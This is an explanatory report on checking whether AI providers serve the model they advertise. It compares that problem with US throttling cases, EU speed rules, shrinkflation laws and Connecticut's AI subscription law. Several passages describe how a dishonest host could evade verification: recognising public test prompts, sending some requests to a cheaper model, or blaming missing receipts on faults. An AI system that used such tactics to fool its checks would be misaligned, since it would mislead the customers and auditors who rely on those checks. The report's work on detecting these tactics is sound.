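Other researchers save time by proving only a random part of the calculation. The lightweight method in *Towards Verifiable AI* checks a few paths through the network, so a mistake elsewhere could go unnoticed. On Llama 2 7B, the provider needed about 6 milliseconds to commit to its calculation, and the customer needed 12 to check the proof.

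Song designed a sampled proof for closed models that also covers the hidden prompt and private reasoning, and lets the provider keep its normal software. At the default setting, an answer can pass even if almost half of its computation or tokens break the rules. Lowering that limit to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much work. The default would still expose a provider that sent one request in ten to a cheaper model, because each answer is checked separately and those from the cheaper model would fail. So far the full proof has run only on small models. A proof for Qwen3-0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many weights as Qwen2.5-32B, took 450 seconds.

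### Tests published by model makers

Moonshot AI, the Chinese lab behind the open Kimi models, tests whether other companies run them correctly. Its K2 Vendor Verifier sends a fixed set of prompts to a host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API. The verifier checks when the model uses a software tool and whether it writes the instruction in the right format, according to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*. Karvonen and colleagues report that some hosts' tool use was only 61% to 72% similar to Moonshot's.

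In November 2025 results from Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier*, Kimi K2 Thinking made 1,958 tool calls through Moonshot's API and 1,703 through the hosting company Fireworks, or 13% fewer. Every call had the right format, so a test of format alone would have missed the difference.

A host can get poor results from the genuine model, so poor results alone do not show that it has swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer ran a genuine copy of Moonshot's Kimi K2 on vLLM, a popular open-source serving program. Moonshot's API had made 1,286 tool calls without a format error, but the engineer's first results were so bad that the post calls the setup "broken". Moonshot also traced many complaints about low benchmark scores to hosts using the wrong sampling settings.

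The lab has since released a broader test, described in Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It adds image reading, programming and long mathematics problems, which can expose quantization that short questions miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two eight-chip servers. Moonshot plans to publish a ranking of hosts and gives them early access to new models so they can fix problems before release.

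These tests help find faults, but most of the prompts are public, so a dishonest host could recognize them. Moonshot also sells access to the models, so it competes with the hosts it grades.

### What a valid receipt leaves open

If every receipt is true, anyone can check an open model by downloading its weights, calculating their hash and comparing it with the receipt. For a closed model, as Cai and colleagues acknowledge, customers can confirm only that the model's name always goes with the same hash, not that the hash belongs to the model that produced the advertised benchmark scores. An independent evaluator could solve this problem by publishing the hash of the weights it tested alongside its results.

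A provider can also run the right weights and still deliberately weaken the answer, as with two of the methods in Anthropic's hidden safeguard for Claude Fable 5. A receipt therefore needs to cover the system prompt, the reasoning effort and the software. But the hash of a secret prompt doesn't reveal what the prompt says, so customers could see that the provider had changed it without knowing whether the change was harmful. An auditor would have to read the prompt and inspect the software.

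Receipts also don't show which model handled requests that didn't get one. A provider could issue true receipts for 90% of requests, send the rest to a cheaper model and blame the missing receipts on a technical fault. Developers can prevent this by having their programs reject any answer without a valid receipt. People who use a provider's own app would need a separate program to check receipts, because otherwise they would be relying on the provider's software to report missing or invalid ones.

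### What is in use in 2026

Secure hardware is the most mature of the methods that could cover every answer. Nvidia has built it into its last two generations of data center chips, and the measured slowdown is small enough for commercial use. Moonshot's tests are public, and TOPLOC has been used to check the work of untrusted computers in a real training project.

Cryptographic proofs are only starting to become a product. The Israeli startup Attestable raised $20 million in August 2026 to sell them to companies and governments, according to CTech's *RAND, 8200, StarkWare and SSI alumni raise $20 million to secure AI*. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* notes that Attestable describes its published speeds as early results from a single chip. Attestable's system handles up to about 16,000 tokens and, like Sable, requires integer arithmetic.

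Song wrote in November 2026 that customers of the leading labs' closed models cannot verify the model, its precision, the hidden prompt or the amount of reasoning. This is a general statement rather than a survey of each lab's products, and some business customers may have private arrangements. The published demonstrations of all these methods used open models. Anthropic built one of the fastest proof systems and demonstrated it on Meta's Llama rather than on Claude. Contracts typically do not tie the model on the customer's bill to the weights that the provider actually ran, according to *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026).

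## What did it take to police internet throttling?

Internet providers can throttle a service, or slow it on purpose, and for years their customers had no easy way to tell throttling from an ordinary bad connection. US regulators eventually acted against several companies that throttled customers secretly or without clear notice. To do so, they needed a quantity that anyone could measure, a company promise to compare it with, and a way to allow for reasonable management of a busy network. They also needed legal authority over the company, and the question of authority took the longest to settle.

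### How users caught Comcast

Around May 2007, customers of Comcast, then the second-largest US internet provider, began reporting trouble with BitTorrent, a system for sharing files directly between users' computers. Robb Topolski, a subscriber, ran a packet sniffer, a program that records the packets of data entering and leaving a computer. He found unexpected reset packets, which tell a computer to close a connection, and suspected that Comcast was sending them.

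The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, asked Comcast about the reports. Comcast denied targeting any application, so the group ran its own test, which Eckersley, von Lohmann and Schoen (2007) describe:

1. A computer on Comcast's network offered a public domain book through BitTorrent, and a computer elsewhere tried to download it.
2. Packet sniffers recorded everything that each computer sent and received.
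3. Each computer received reset packets, typically three to five, that appeared to come from the other.
4. Neither computer's log showed that it had sent them.

Something between the two computers must therefore have forged the packets. The researchers repeated the test in California and Oregon and on other companies' connections, and only incoming connections to Comcast customers were cut off. This was much stronger evidence than a slow download, which could have many causes. The EFF published software and instructions so other experts could run the test.

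The Associated Press ran similar tests and brought the story to wide attention in October 2007. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, recounts in *Formal Complaint of Free Press and Public Knowledge Against Comcast Corporation* (2008) that Comcast changed its explanation more than once. In August 2007 a spokesman had denied that Comcast throttled any traffic. After the tests, the company admitted interfering with file sharing but said it did so only during heavy congestion. Topolski then showed that about 40% of his BitTorrent uploads failed, whatever the time of day or day of the week. In July 2008 Comcast conceded that its system acted regardless of the time or the overall level of congestion.

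The tests were better at proving the interference than at measuring its extent. Comcast admitted disrupting about 10% of uploads through file-sharing programs, while Germany's Max Planck Institute put the figure at 20% to 80%, depending on the time of day.

### The FCC's order and its reversal

Two advocacy groups, Free Press and Public Knowledge, complained to the FCC in November 2007. In August 2008 the commissioners voted three to two against Comcast.

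Comcast argued that it was only managing congestion. The FCC accepted for the sake of argument that this was a critically important aim, but it required the method to fit the aim closely, and Comcast's didn't. It cut off people who used little data if they used BitTorrent, and left heavy users alone if they used other software. It also operated when the network wasn't busy. The FCC suggested that Comcast could instead charge the heaviest users more or slow them down, whatever software they used. A provider could still manage its network, but it had to justify singling out one application.

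Comcast also claimed that it had always disclosed its practices, because its terms of use mentioned speed limits. The FCC rejected this defense. Every connection has some speed limit, and even a well-informed customer could not have learned from those terms that Comcast was interfering with file sharing. Secrecy also hurt the companies that made file-sharing software, because customers would blame the program when it stopped working.

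Comcast had already promised to replace the system by the end of 2008. The FCC gave it 30 days to reveal what equipment it had used, where and when, and which applications it had affected. Comcast also had to submit a plan with interim targets and publish the details of its new system, including the thresholds at which it would limit customers. If it failed to file these documents or broke its promise, an order to stop would take effect automatically. The FCC imposed no fine, partly because this was its first such case. Comcast welcomed that decision and pointed out that it had set the end-of-2008 deadline itself four months earlier.

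Comcast complied but challenged the order in court, and won in April 2010. In *Comcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission*, Judge Tatel (2010) explained that Congress had given the FCC no express power over internet service. The FCC could still act if its order supported a duty that Congress had assigned to it, but the agency had relied mainly on general statements of policy, which create no such duty. The judges did not consider whether Comcast's conduct was reasonable.

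The customers had already got most of what they wanted, probably more because of publicity and the threat of an order than because of the FCC's legal power. The FCC turned out not to have that power, so it could not use the same legal theory against the next company.

### AT&T's "unlimited" plans

The next major case concerned AT&T's written promise of "unlimited" mobile data. In 2007, AT&T was the only US carrier for the iPhone and sold its customers unlimited data for a flat monthly fee. It stopped offering the plan to new smartphone customers in 2010 but let existing ones keep it. In 2011, it began slowing those customers' data for the rest of the billing month once they passed a threshold that could be as low as 2 gigabytes.

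The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, sued AT&T in October 2014. According to the FTC's (2014) summary of its complaint, AT&T had throttled at least 3.5 million customers more than 25 million times, often cutting their speeds by 80% to 90%. Customers could still use data, but the FTC argued that web browsing, navigation and video became difficult or nearly impossible.

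As with Comcast, congestion did not explain the practice. AT&T applied the slowdown whether or not the network was busy, and it did not slow customers who paid for a set amount of data. Judge McKeown (2018), in *FTC v. AT&T Mobility LLC*, took these facts from the FTC's complaint, and no court held a trial to test them.

Unlike Comcast, AT&T had given its customers some notice of the throttling. Ad Law Access' *FTC Claims that AT&T Failed to Deliver on ‘Unlimited’ Data Promises* (2014) reports AT&T's defense that it had announced the program in bills and in a press release that led to nearly 2,000 news stories. AT&T added that it texted customers before slowing their data and that the program had affected only about 3% of customers. It had also put detailed information on its websites, according to CommLawBlog's *Unprecedented fine for reducing data speeds in “unlimited” data plans* (2015).

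The FTC objected that these notices did not tell customers how much slower their service would become, or that AT&T was slowing it deliberately. AT&T's customer contracts did not mention the threshold. Some customers received only one notice, in a bill, according to RCR Wireless' *FTC claims AT&T Mobility’s ‘unlimited’ data throttling ‘unfair and deceptive’*. The same article cites the FTC's count of more than 190,000 customer calls to AT&T about throttling.

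People in AT&T's own focus groups had strongly objected to the idea of throttling and felt that "unlimited should mean unlimited". The company still charged an early termination fee, typically hundreds of dollars, to customers who left because of the throttling. The FTC accused AT&T of acting unfairly by changing the plan while customers were locked into a contract and, separately, of deceiving others by letting them renew without properly explaining the throttling. Better notices would have addressed only the deception charge.

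### Which agency could act?

AT&T's main legal defense was that the FTC had no authority over it. The law exempts common carriers from FTC authority. These are businesses, such as telephone companies, that must serve the public on equal terms and that other agencies regulate. AT&T argued that because it was a telephone company, the exemption covered everything it did. The FTC replied that the exemption covered only AT&T's telephone service, since mobile data was not a common carrier service when the FTC sued.

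A district court agreed with the FTC, but three appeals judges sided with AT&T in 2016. Under their ruling, a company that ran a telephone service was exempt from FTC oversight, even when it sold services that the FCC didn't regulate as telephone service. Both agencies agreed that this created a potential gap where neither could act, according to Inside Privacy's *Ninth Circuit Decision Provides Critical Win to FTC*. A larger panel of the same court reversed the ruling in February 2018. Judge McKeown wrote that the exemption depended on the company's activity, not on the type of company.

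The FCC had complicated the dispute in 2015 by reclassifying mobile data as a common carrier service. The court held that this change applied only to the future, so the FTC could still pursue AT&T for its earlier conduct. By then the FTC had spent more than three years establishing that it could bring the case.

The FCC had meanwhile opened its own case, and in June 2015 it proposed fining AT&T $100 million under the transparency rule it had adopted in 2010. The rule requires providers to give customers enough accurate information to make an informed choice, according to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2015). The FCC considered the word "unlimited" itself misleading. The case was the first time it had enforced the rule, according to Perkins Coie's *FCC’s $100M AT&T Penalty Based on Net Neutrality Transparency* (2015), and the commissioners again split three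 to two. AT&T contested the fine, arguing that the FCC had pulled the figure "out of thin air" to force a settlement, according to RCR Wireless' *AT&T fighting $100M data throttling fine from FCC*.

### The settlements

AT&T settled with the FTC for $60 million in November 2019, eight years after the throttling began. Divided among 3.5 million customers, that is about $17 each. AT&T returned $52 million in 2020 through bill credits and checks. In 2024 the FTC sent nearly $6.3 million more in 267,734 payments, or about $24 each, to people who had filed a valid claim and had not yet received a refund. It later sent more payments to former customers who had not collected that money.

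The settlement barred AT&T from advertising the speed or amount of its mobile data without prominently disclosing any important limits, but it did not forbid throttling itself. The FTC explained that on a web page, the limits must appear close to the claim, and that a link or pop-up is not enough. These requirements addressed the weakness of AT&T's earlier notices, which customers could easily miss when choosing a plan.

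AT&T kept slowing some customers' data. On the day of the settlement, the Associated Press (2019) found that AT&T warned on its website of possible slowdowns on its unlimited plans. New customers could now consider the limit before buying, but could avoid it only if AT&T or a rival offered a suitable plan without one.

The FTC had settled a similar case much faster. TracFone, the largest US seller of prepaid mobile service, had advertised "unlimited" plans since 2009 for about $45 a month, while throttling some customers and cutting off others. In January 2015 it agreed to pay $40 million rather than spend years fighting over jurisdiction (FTC, 2015). By then, customers had been buying these plans for more than five years.

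### Measuring throttling on a large scale

The Comcast test required technical skill. Researchers led by David Choffnes at Northeastern University later built Wehe, a phone app that lets anyone check whether a provider slows a service such as YouTube or Netflix. The app replays a recording of the service's traffic over the user's connection. It then sends the same amount of data with the same timing, but with the contents altered so that the network can't recognize the service. If the provider slows the service only when its traffic is recognizable, the first run will be slower.

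Speeds vary from moment to moment, so the app compares the whole range of speeds in each run. It uses a version of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|.

F₁(x) is the share of speed readings at or below x in the first run, and F₂(x) is the share in the second. Suppose 90% of readings for the recognizable video are at or below 2 megabits per second, compared with 5% for the altered version. The gap at that speed is 85 percentage points, far more than ordinary variation would likely produce.

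In 2019 the researchers published results from about a million tests by some 126,000 users. They found 30 providers in seven countries that treated some services differently, including the main US mobile carriers, which slowed video. The carriers slowed it at all hours, so congestion again could not fully explain the practice.

Some carriers didn't dispute the measurements but replied that customers had chosen plans with lower video quality. Wehe can't check this because it has no data on which plan a customer bought. Some users' tests suggested that Sprint was slowing Skype, but Sprint denied singling it out. Wehe also sends its recordings from its own servers, so it can miss throttling by a provider that recognizes a service by its internet address rather than by the contents of the traffic.

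The FCC's program Measuring Broadband America, which published its first report in 2011, measures overall connection speed. Volunteers connect a device to their home router that tests the line when nobody is using it, and the FCC compares the results with the speeds that providers advertise. In the first report, most large providers came reasonably close to their advertised speeds at busy times, but Cablevision delivered only a little over half. A year later it delivered more than it advertised. The public comparison probably helped, although Cablevision may already have planned the improvements.

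This program depends on the providers' cooperation. Providers confirm which speed each household has bought, so they can learn which homes are on the panel and could give those homes better service, though they sign a code of conduct that forbids this. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that AT&T had pressed the FCC to leave out poor results for its older DSL lines.

### The disclosure rule that survived

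The FCC's transparency rule has outlasted its rules against blocking and throttling, which courts and later commissioners have repeatedly overturned.

| Year | Rules against blocking and throttling | Transparency rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | FCC adopts the first rules | FCC adopts it |
| 2014 | Court strikes down the main rules | Court leaves it in place |
| 2015 | FCC adopts stronger rules | FCC expands it |
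| 2017 | FCC votes to repeal them | FCC keeps a revised version |
| 2024 | FCC restores them | FCC keeps it |
| 2025 | Court strikes them down | It remains in force |

The court's 2014 reasoning helps explain the difference. Rules that tell a provider how to carry everyone's traffic treat it as a common carrier, and the FCC had chosen not to classify internet providers as common carriers. A provider that is only required to describe its service can still run its network as it likes.

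The latest reversal came on 2 January 2025, when the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled that internet access is an "information service" and not a common carrier service. The Supreme Court had decided the year before that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law, so the FCC can't restore the rules just by changing the classification again, as it had in 2015 and 2024. But the ruling also means that, under the decision in the AT&T case, the common carrier exemption no longer covers internet access. The FTC can therefore act against a provider that breaks its promises, but this power depends on the provider having made them.

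Congress strengthened the disclosure duty in 2021 by ordering the FCC to require broadband labels, which resemble food nutrition labels. Large providers had to start displaying them in April 2024, and smaller ones in October. Each label gives a plan's price, fees, data allowance, typical speeds and typical delay, and links to the provider's network management policy. In October 2025 the FCC proposed dropping several requirements, such as reading the label aloud to customers who call and listing certain fees separately. The FCC can simplify the labels, but it can't abolish them without Congress.

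A label makes plans easier to compare, but it would not have exposed Comcast. The company could have published accurate typical speeds while it cut off BitTorrent users, because those speeds describe the connection as a whole. To learn about the practice, customers would have had to follow the link and find an honest description of it.

### Speeds in European contracts

The European Union ties what internet providers promise more directly to what can be measured. Article 4 of Regulation 2015/2120 requires home internet contracts to state the minimum, normally available, maximum and advertised speeds for downloads and uploads. Mobile contracts need to state only the estimated maximum and advertised speeds. Every contract must also explain how the provider manages traffic, how this could affect the customer, and what the customer can do if the service falls short.

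If the actual speed is continuously or regularly very different from the speed in the contract, the customer can prove it with a measuring tool certified by the national regulator. The law then treats the provider as having broken the contract. The customer doesn't have to prove why the connection was slow or that the provider intended it.

The regulation doesn't define a significant difference, so national authorities have to. Germany's regulator asks customers to run 30 tests over three days with its own software. A home connection fails if any one of these is true:

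- On at least two of the days, no test reaches 90% of the maximum speed.
- Fewer than 90% of the tests reach the normally available speed.
- On at least two of the days, at least one test falls below the minimum speed.

Suppose a contract promises a normal speed of 80 megabits per second. The provider passes that criterion if at least 27 of the 30 tests reach that speed. If fewer do, the customer can pay less or end the contract. German law added these remedies in December 2021, six years after the EU adopted the regulation. In countries whose regulator has not certified a measurement tool, customers have to prove a breach another way.

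The method works because the provider has to state a speed in the contract and the customer can measure it at home, whereas there is no agreed unit for the quality of an AI model's answers. Like the broadband label, a speed test doesn't show whether the provider is slowing one application. A provider could also give the test itself priority. A separate article of the regulation therefore bans blocking and throttling particular services. It allows reasonable traffic management, which must be transparent and proportionate, serve technical rather than commercial needs, and last no longer than necessary. Regulators need tests like Wehe or access to the provider's own records to enforce that ban.

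## What do shrinkflation rules require, and do they work?

Shrinkflation means putting less of a product in a similar package without cutting the price to match. The package states the quantity, so anyone who kept an old one can prove the change, but few shoppers keep them. Since 2024, several countries have required manufacturers or shops to point out the reduction. In a related practice called skimpflation, the quantity and price stay the same but the quality falls, usually because of cheaper ingredients. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Same price but less product* gives examples such as palm oil in place of butter, or ready meals with less meat and more water.

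### Why shoppers miss it

Shrinkflation raises the unit price, which is the price per kilogram or liter. If a 100-gram chocolate bar shrinks to 90 grams at the same price, its unit price rises by 11.1% (1/0.9 − 1). But shoppers may go on buying as if nothing had changed. *Bounded Attention and Attenuated Elasticities* (2026) uses a model in which people respond to only part of a price change and otherwise assume the price they are used to:

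perceived price = usual price + m × (actual price − usual price).

Here m is the share of the price change that the shopper notices, from 0 to 1. If the bar's unit price rises from €10 to €11.11 per kilogram and m is 0.2, the shopper behaves as if the new price were €10.22. A notice in the shop is meant to raise m.

*Shrinkflation and Consumer Demand* (Janssen and Kasinger, 2025) used sales records from 2010 to 2020, covering up to 50,000 US stores, to find cases in which a store permanently replaced a product with a smaller or larger version. Products that shrank accounted for 1.89% of sales, and products that grew accounted for 0.35%. In the year after a reduction, the price per unit of volume was about 12% higher on average than in the year before. Sales of the shrunken products rose by about 6%, though this simple before-and-after comparison doesn't adjust for inflation.

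The researchers then estimated how demand responds to price and size separately. A 1% price increase reduced sales by about 1.19%, while a 1% size reduction reduced them by 0.56%. By these estimates, a company that shrinks a product by 10% loses about 5.7% of its sales (1 − 0.9^0.56). If it instead raises the price by 11.1%, which has the same effect on the unit price, it loses about 11.8% (1 − 1.111^−1.19). The response to size was close to zero for products that had shrunk and much stronger for products that had grown, probably because companies advertise a larger package but don't mention a smaller one.

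Shoppers may also respond weakly to package size because some of them want smaller packages. Janssen and Kasinger doubt that this explains most of the reductions, because sizes fell especially often in products that people use many times, such as detergent and cereal. *Does Shrinkflation Harm Consumers?*, a working paper on ice cream, estimates that households at every income level prefer a smaller tub to an equivalent price increase. That is a good reason not to ban shrinkflation, but it is a weak argument against disclosure because a shopper who prefers the smaller tub can still buy it after reading a notice.

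Many countries require shops to display unit prices. Shoppers could use these to spot shrinkflation if they remembered the old unit price, but The Conversation's *All-new smaller size* (2022) points out that shops don't have to show it. In March 2025 Australia's competition regulator concluded that unit prices alone were not enough. Many shoppers don't remember them even for products they buy regularly, and they have little reason to check when the ticket price is unchanged. According to DLA Piper's *Global Guide to Shrinkflation*, the regulator recommended that supermarkets also display the previous price, quantity or unit price, perhaps for one or two months. Janssen and Kasinger cite a US working paper by Lee that also found mandatory unit prices had only a minimal effect on how shoppers respond.

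### Who has to tell shoppers, and when

The table compares the main rules. Hungary's entry describes its decree as of spring 2025, and Italy has two entries because its government has proposed replacing the current text.

| Country | Who must tell shoppers | What triggers the duty | Where and for how long | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungary, from February 2024 | Retailers with annual sales above 1 billion forints | Smaller package than in a fixed earlier period | At the point of sale, 2 months | 1 million forints |
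| France, from July 2024 | Mainly food stores larger than 400 m² | Smaller quantity and higher unit price | On or near the product, 2 months | €15,000 for a company |
| South Korea, from August 2024 | Manufacturers | Smaller quantity without a matching price cut | On the package, in shops or on a website, 3 months | 5 million won, then 10 million |
| Austria, from April 2026 | Food and drugstore retailers with a store larger than 400 m² or more than five branches | Package looks the same size, and unit price rises at least 3% | On or near the product, or on a sign at the entrance, 60 days | €10,000, or €15,000 for repeat offenses |
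| Italy, text applying from July 2026 | Manufacturers | Smaller quantity in the same packaging, and higher unit price | On the package, 6 months | None in the article itself |
| Italy, draft of April 2026 | Retailers, using a notice from the manufacturer | The same, except for more effective formulas | In the shop or online, 3 months | None in the draft itself |

Brazil also puts the duty on manufacturers. A 2021 Justice Ministry ordinance requires them to print the old quantity, the new quantity and the difference on the package for at least six months.

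The French Ministry for the Economy's *Order of 16 April 2024* (2024) requires shops to use a set sentence that gives the old and new quantities and the increase in the unit price, in type as large as the unit price. Austria's law is looser about the wording, and its sample text states only that there is less content at a higher price. Retailers with five or fewer branches can put one large sign at the entrance of each store above 400 m², according to Wirtschaftskammer Österreich's *Neues Anti-Mogelpackungs-Gesetz* (2026). Shoppers would then have to remember the sign when they reach the right shelf.

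Retailers can only announce reductions they know about. According to DLA Piper, French retailers have to ask their suppliers. Hungary requires the manufacturer or first distributor to inform both the retailer and the consumer protection authority in writing, and the authority publishes the reductions on a website. In Austria, a retailer isn't fined if it can prove that neither the manufacturer nor the importer told it about the reduction. Retailers that accuse suppliers of shrinkflation on their own initiative take a legal risk. Before the French order, suppliers took two retailers to court over signs about shrinkflation. One retailer had evidence for its claims and avoided a penalty, but the other was penalized for an unfair and misleading practice.

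The choice of baseline matters when a product shrinks several times. Hungary compares the current package with the standard one sold between January 2020 and July 2023, so a company can't reset the comparison with each small cut. Products launched after July 2023 have no package from that period to compare. Austria has no such fixed period. Two cuts of 2.5% at the same price would each raise the unit price by 2.6%, below the 3% that triggers a notice, but together they would raise it by 5.2%. If inspectors judge each cut separately, neither would require a notice.

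Most of the fines are small. The Korea Times (2024) put South Korea's first fine at about $3,700. A manufacturer that saved 100 won on each package would recover the fine after selling 50,000 packages. Austria must warn a retailer in writing and give it time to comply before fining it. But competitors and consumer groups there can also sue, which could cost a company much more, according to Schönherr's *Spotlight on shrinkflation* (2026).

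### Italy's dispute with the European Commission

Italy chose to put its notice on the front of the package, where it is most visible. This created a problem under EU law because a manufacturer that sells the same package across Europe would need a special wrapper or sticker for Italy. EU countries must therefore send drafts of such rules to the Commission and wait for objections.

The Commission objected on 12 December 2024, but Italy passed the law four days later without changing it. In March 2025 the Commission opened infringement proceedings. It accepted that shoppers should know about reductions but considered a label on every package disproportionate and a barrier to trade, according to CE Report's *Italy faces EU infringement over "shrinkflation" product labels*. DLA Piper warned that Italian courts might have to disregard the law because Italy had not followed the EU procedure.

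Italy planned to start enforcing the label in April 2025 but postponed it, eventually to July 2026. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Reduced packaging but same price, mandatory labelling postponed until 2026* describes one of the delays. *Amendments to the regulations on the repackaging of pre-packaged products* sets out a draft that the government sent to the Commission in April 2026. The draft would move the notice from the package to the shop and halve the time it must be displayed.

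Bergamini (2026) reported in *Shrinkflation, da oggi le nuove regole* that Italy's new rules took effect on 15 July, when the deadline for EU objections expired. That date comes from the consumer group Codacons, which considers the draft approved because the deadline passed. Under the EU procedure, however, the passing of the deadline only allows a government to adopt its draft. Until Italy does so, the older text, which puts the label on the package, formally remains the law.

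In December 2024, Austria's ministry for labor and the economy objected that Italy's draft covered matters that EU food labeling law had already settled. Austria then passed its own law, which requires notices in shops. Shop notices are easier to defend because they don't require different packaging, but Schönherr considers it unresolved whether EU consumer law leaves room for them.

### The Milka case

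Courts can also act under general laws against misleading customers. In early 2025 the food company Mondelez reduced several Milka chocolate bars from 100 to 90 grams. A consumer group, Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg, sued, and a regional court in Bremen ruled in its favor on 13 May 2026.

The new wrapper stated the correct weight, and the court found nothing wrong with it on its own. It misled people because it looked like the old one, so regular buyers would assume they were still getting 100 grams. According to Landgericht Bremen's *Urteil im Verfahren Verbraucherzentrale Hamburg gegen Mondelez* (2026), Mondelez should have put a clear notice on the package for at least four months. The company could choose the form of the notice, but shoppers had to have a realistic chance of noticing it while buying. A Hamburg court had reached a similar conclusion about another product in 2024 and required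 a notice for at least three months.

The Bremen judgment was not yet final, and Mondelez had a month to appeal. Violating it could bring fines of up to €250,000, according to Brussels Signal's *Milka chocolate bar ‘shrinkflation is consumer deception’, German court rules* (2026). That is far more than any of the special shrinkflation rules in the table allow.

Stol.it reported that consumer advocates put the hidden price increase at about 48%. The smaller bar alone raises the unit price by only 11%, so the shelf price must also have risen by about a third (1.48 × 0.9 = 1.33), which shoppers could see.

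### Empty space in American packages

US lawsuits usually compare a package with its current contents. Customers argue that "slack-fill", empty space that serves no purpose, makes them expect more than they get. Federal rules allow empty space for reasons such as protecting the product or settling during transport. Courts ask whether a reasonable consumer would be misled, and a correct weight on the label doesn't always defeat the claim.

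These cases are hard to win. Benesch's *Not Quite Full of It* (2025) describes a suit over boxes of Mike and Ike and Hot Tamales candy that were allegedly about 35% empty. The manufacturer, Just Born, defeated the plaintiff's attempt to sue on behalf of all buyers, then settled with the plaintiff individually. In September 2025 a California court dismissed a complaint about SkinnyPop popcorn, partly because the customers had ignored the stated weight, but let them try again.

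A manufacturer can avoid a slack-fill claim by shrinking the package along with the contents, and buyers may still not notice that they are getting less. The German approach suits shrinkflation better because it accounts for what customers had learned to expect from the earlier product.

### Do the notices change anything?

No government appears to have published an evaluation of whether these notices affect sales or lead manufacturers to restore the old size. Among the rules that prescribe a sentence and cover a large national market, France's has been in force the longest, but there are no published figures on how many shops comply. Perrier (2024), in *Comment l'industrie contourne l'obligation d'affichage de la "Shrinkflation"*, reported that the industry was evading the rule three months after it took effect.

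South Korea's published counts of shrunken products are weak evidence of whether its rule worked. The Korea Consumer Agency found 37 in roughly the year before the government drafted the rule, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Stopping Capacity Manipulation*. It found four in the third quarter of 2024, down from an earlier average of about nine per quarter. But the rule took effect only in August, and at least one of the four companies had made its cuts in July, according to the same newspaper's *Price Increase Trick by Reducing Product Volume*. One quarter is also too short to separate the rule's effect from ordinary variation or slowing inflation.

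Some evidence suggests that a visible notice would work. Retail Brew's *Why ‘skimpflation’ irks consumers more than ‘shrinkflation’ or price hikes* reports that 44.3% of consumers who noticed that a product had shrunk switched brands. At that rate, a manufacturer would lose about 4% of its customers if one in ten noticed and about 22% if half did. People who notice without help may care more than average about value, so a notice for everyone would probably have a smaller effect. Customers also need a rival product that hasn't shrunk.

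Researchers could test whether France's shrinkflation notice works by comparing sales of the same shrunken product in food stores just above and just below 400 m², before and after July 2024. Only the larger stores had to display the notice, so a bigger fall in sales there would suggest that it worked.

### Why changes of recipe escape

Codacons expects manufacturers to respond to Italy's rules by lowering quality instead of quantity, which most current rules would not prevent. An inspector can establish shrinkflation by comparing the quantities printed on today's package and an earlier one, and anyone can check both with a scale. There is no equivalent number for the quality of a ready meal or of an AI model's answers.

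A Belgian proposal tries to get around this by using the list of ingredients. If a manufacturer replaced an ingredient with a cheaper one, or reduced its share, without lowering the price, the shop would have to disclose the change for two months, naming both ingredients or giving the percentage reduction. The parties behind the proposal are in opposition, so it may never become law. South Korea's December 2023 plan also covered reductions in the share of any ingredient that appears in the product's name, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Emart, Coupang, and Other Retailers' Voluntary Agreement*.

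Consumers seem to care about such changes. In Retail Brew's figures, 54.1% of those who noticed lower quality switched brands, about ten percentage points more than among those who noticed a smaller size. But an ingredient rule can't cover every change that makes a product worse. For example, a chocolate maker could buy cheaper cocoa beans and keep the same percentage of cocoa on the label.

A smaller quantity can also be harmless. A concentrated detergent may wash as many loads from a smaller bottle, and Italy's draft exempts new formulas that work better if they maintain the product's "overall value for the consumer". This exemption is sensible for detergent, but the draft doesn't define a test for it. An inspector can weigh a bottle in the shop, but would have to wash clothes with both versions to check the manufacturer's claim.

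## What must AI providers already disclose?

No US federal, EU or UK law specifically requires an AI provider to name the model that wrote each answer. General consumer law forbids providers from misleading customers about what they are buying, and EU law limits how a provider may change a digital service during a contract. In 2026 Connecticut began requiring large providers to tell subscribers whether the provider can reduce the quality of a feature, but providers don't have to announce when they do it.

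### Connecticut's subscription law

The rule is section 46 of the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which took effect on 1 October 2026. Inside Privacy's *Connecticut Extends AI Regulation to Subscriptions* (2026) calls it the first AI-specific subscription law its writers have seen. On 27 May, the governor signed a broader version that covered subscriptions to any product that used AI, in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026). Six days later he signed Public Act No. 26-100, which replaced that version. The law firm Wiggin and Dana's guide, *2026 Legislative Session* (2026), lists both versions, but section 67 of the later act repeals the earlier one.

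The law applies to companies that create a generative AI system with more than a million users a month, make it publicly available for personal use, and sell subscriptions to it. Before such a company starts or renews a subscription, or charges for it, it must give the customer a written notice of the key terms and get a written acceptance. For a new subscription, the notice must give enough information for a reasonable consumer to decide whether to buy. That includes:

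- any limits on the quantity or quality of the service, such as token caps, including limits the provider may impose because of the customer's conduct;
- whether the provider has discretion to limit or remove access to any function, or to "reduce the quantity or quality" of it.

A renewal notice has to cover only limits and discretion that are new or have changed.

Only the state's attorney general can enforce the rule, so customers can't sue under it. Inside Privacy puts the penalty at up to $5,000 for each willful violation. The section doesn't specify whether each customer counts as a separate violation. If each one does, a provider that willfully skipped the notice for 10,000 subscribers could owe up to $50 million.

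The law doesn't cover many of the people affected by substitution. According to an analysis by the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), its definition of "consumer" excludes anyone acting in a commercial or employment context. That leaves out developers who build products on an API, and probably many of the programmers who complained about Claude Code. The law also doesn't cover resellers that only pass requests along, because they don't create an AI system. Researchers have found the most evidence of substitution against these sellers.

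It is also unclear whether the law covers a chatbot that produces only text. The act defines generative AI as technology that uses machine learning "to generate images, audio or video". The definition includes systems using natural language processing, which could mean chatbots or just describe one way of making images. The references to tokens and transcription suggest that lawmakers had chatbots in mind. A provider whose app also makes images, as ChatGPT does, would find it hard to argue that it is exempt.

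### Would a general reservation of rights be enough?

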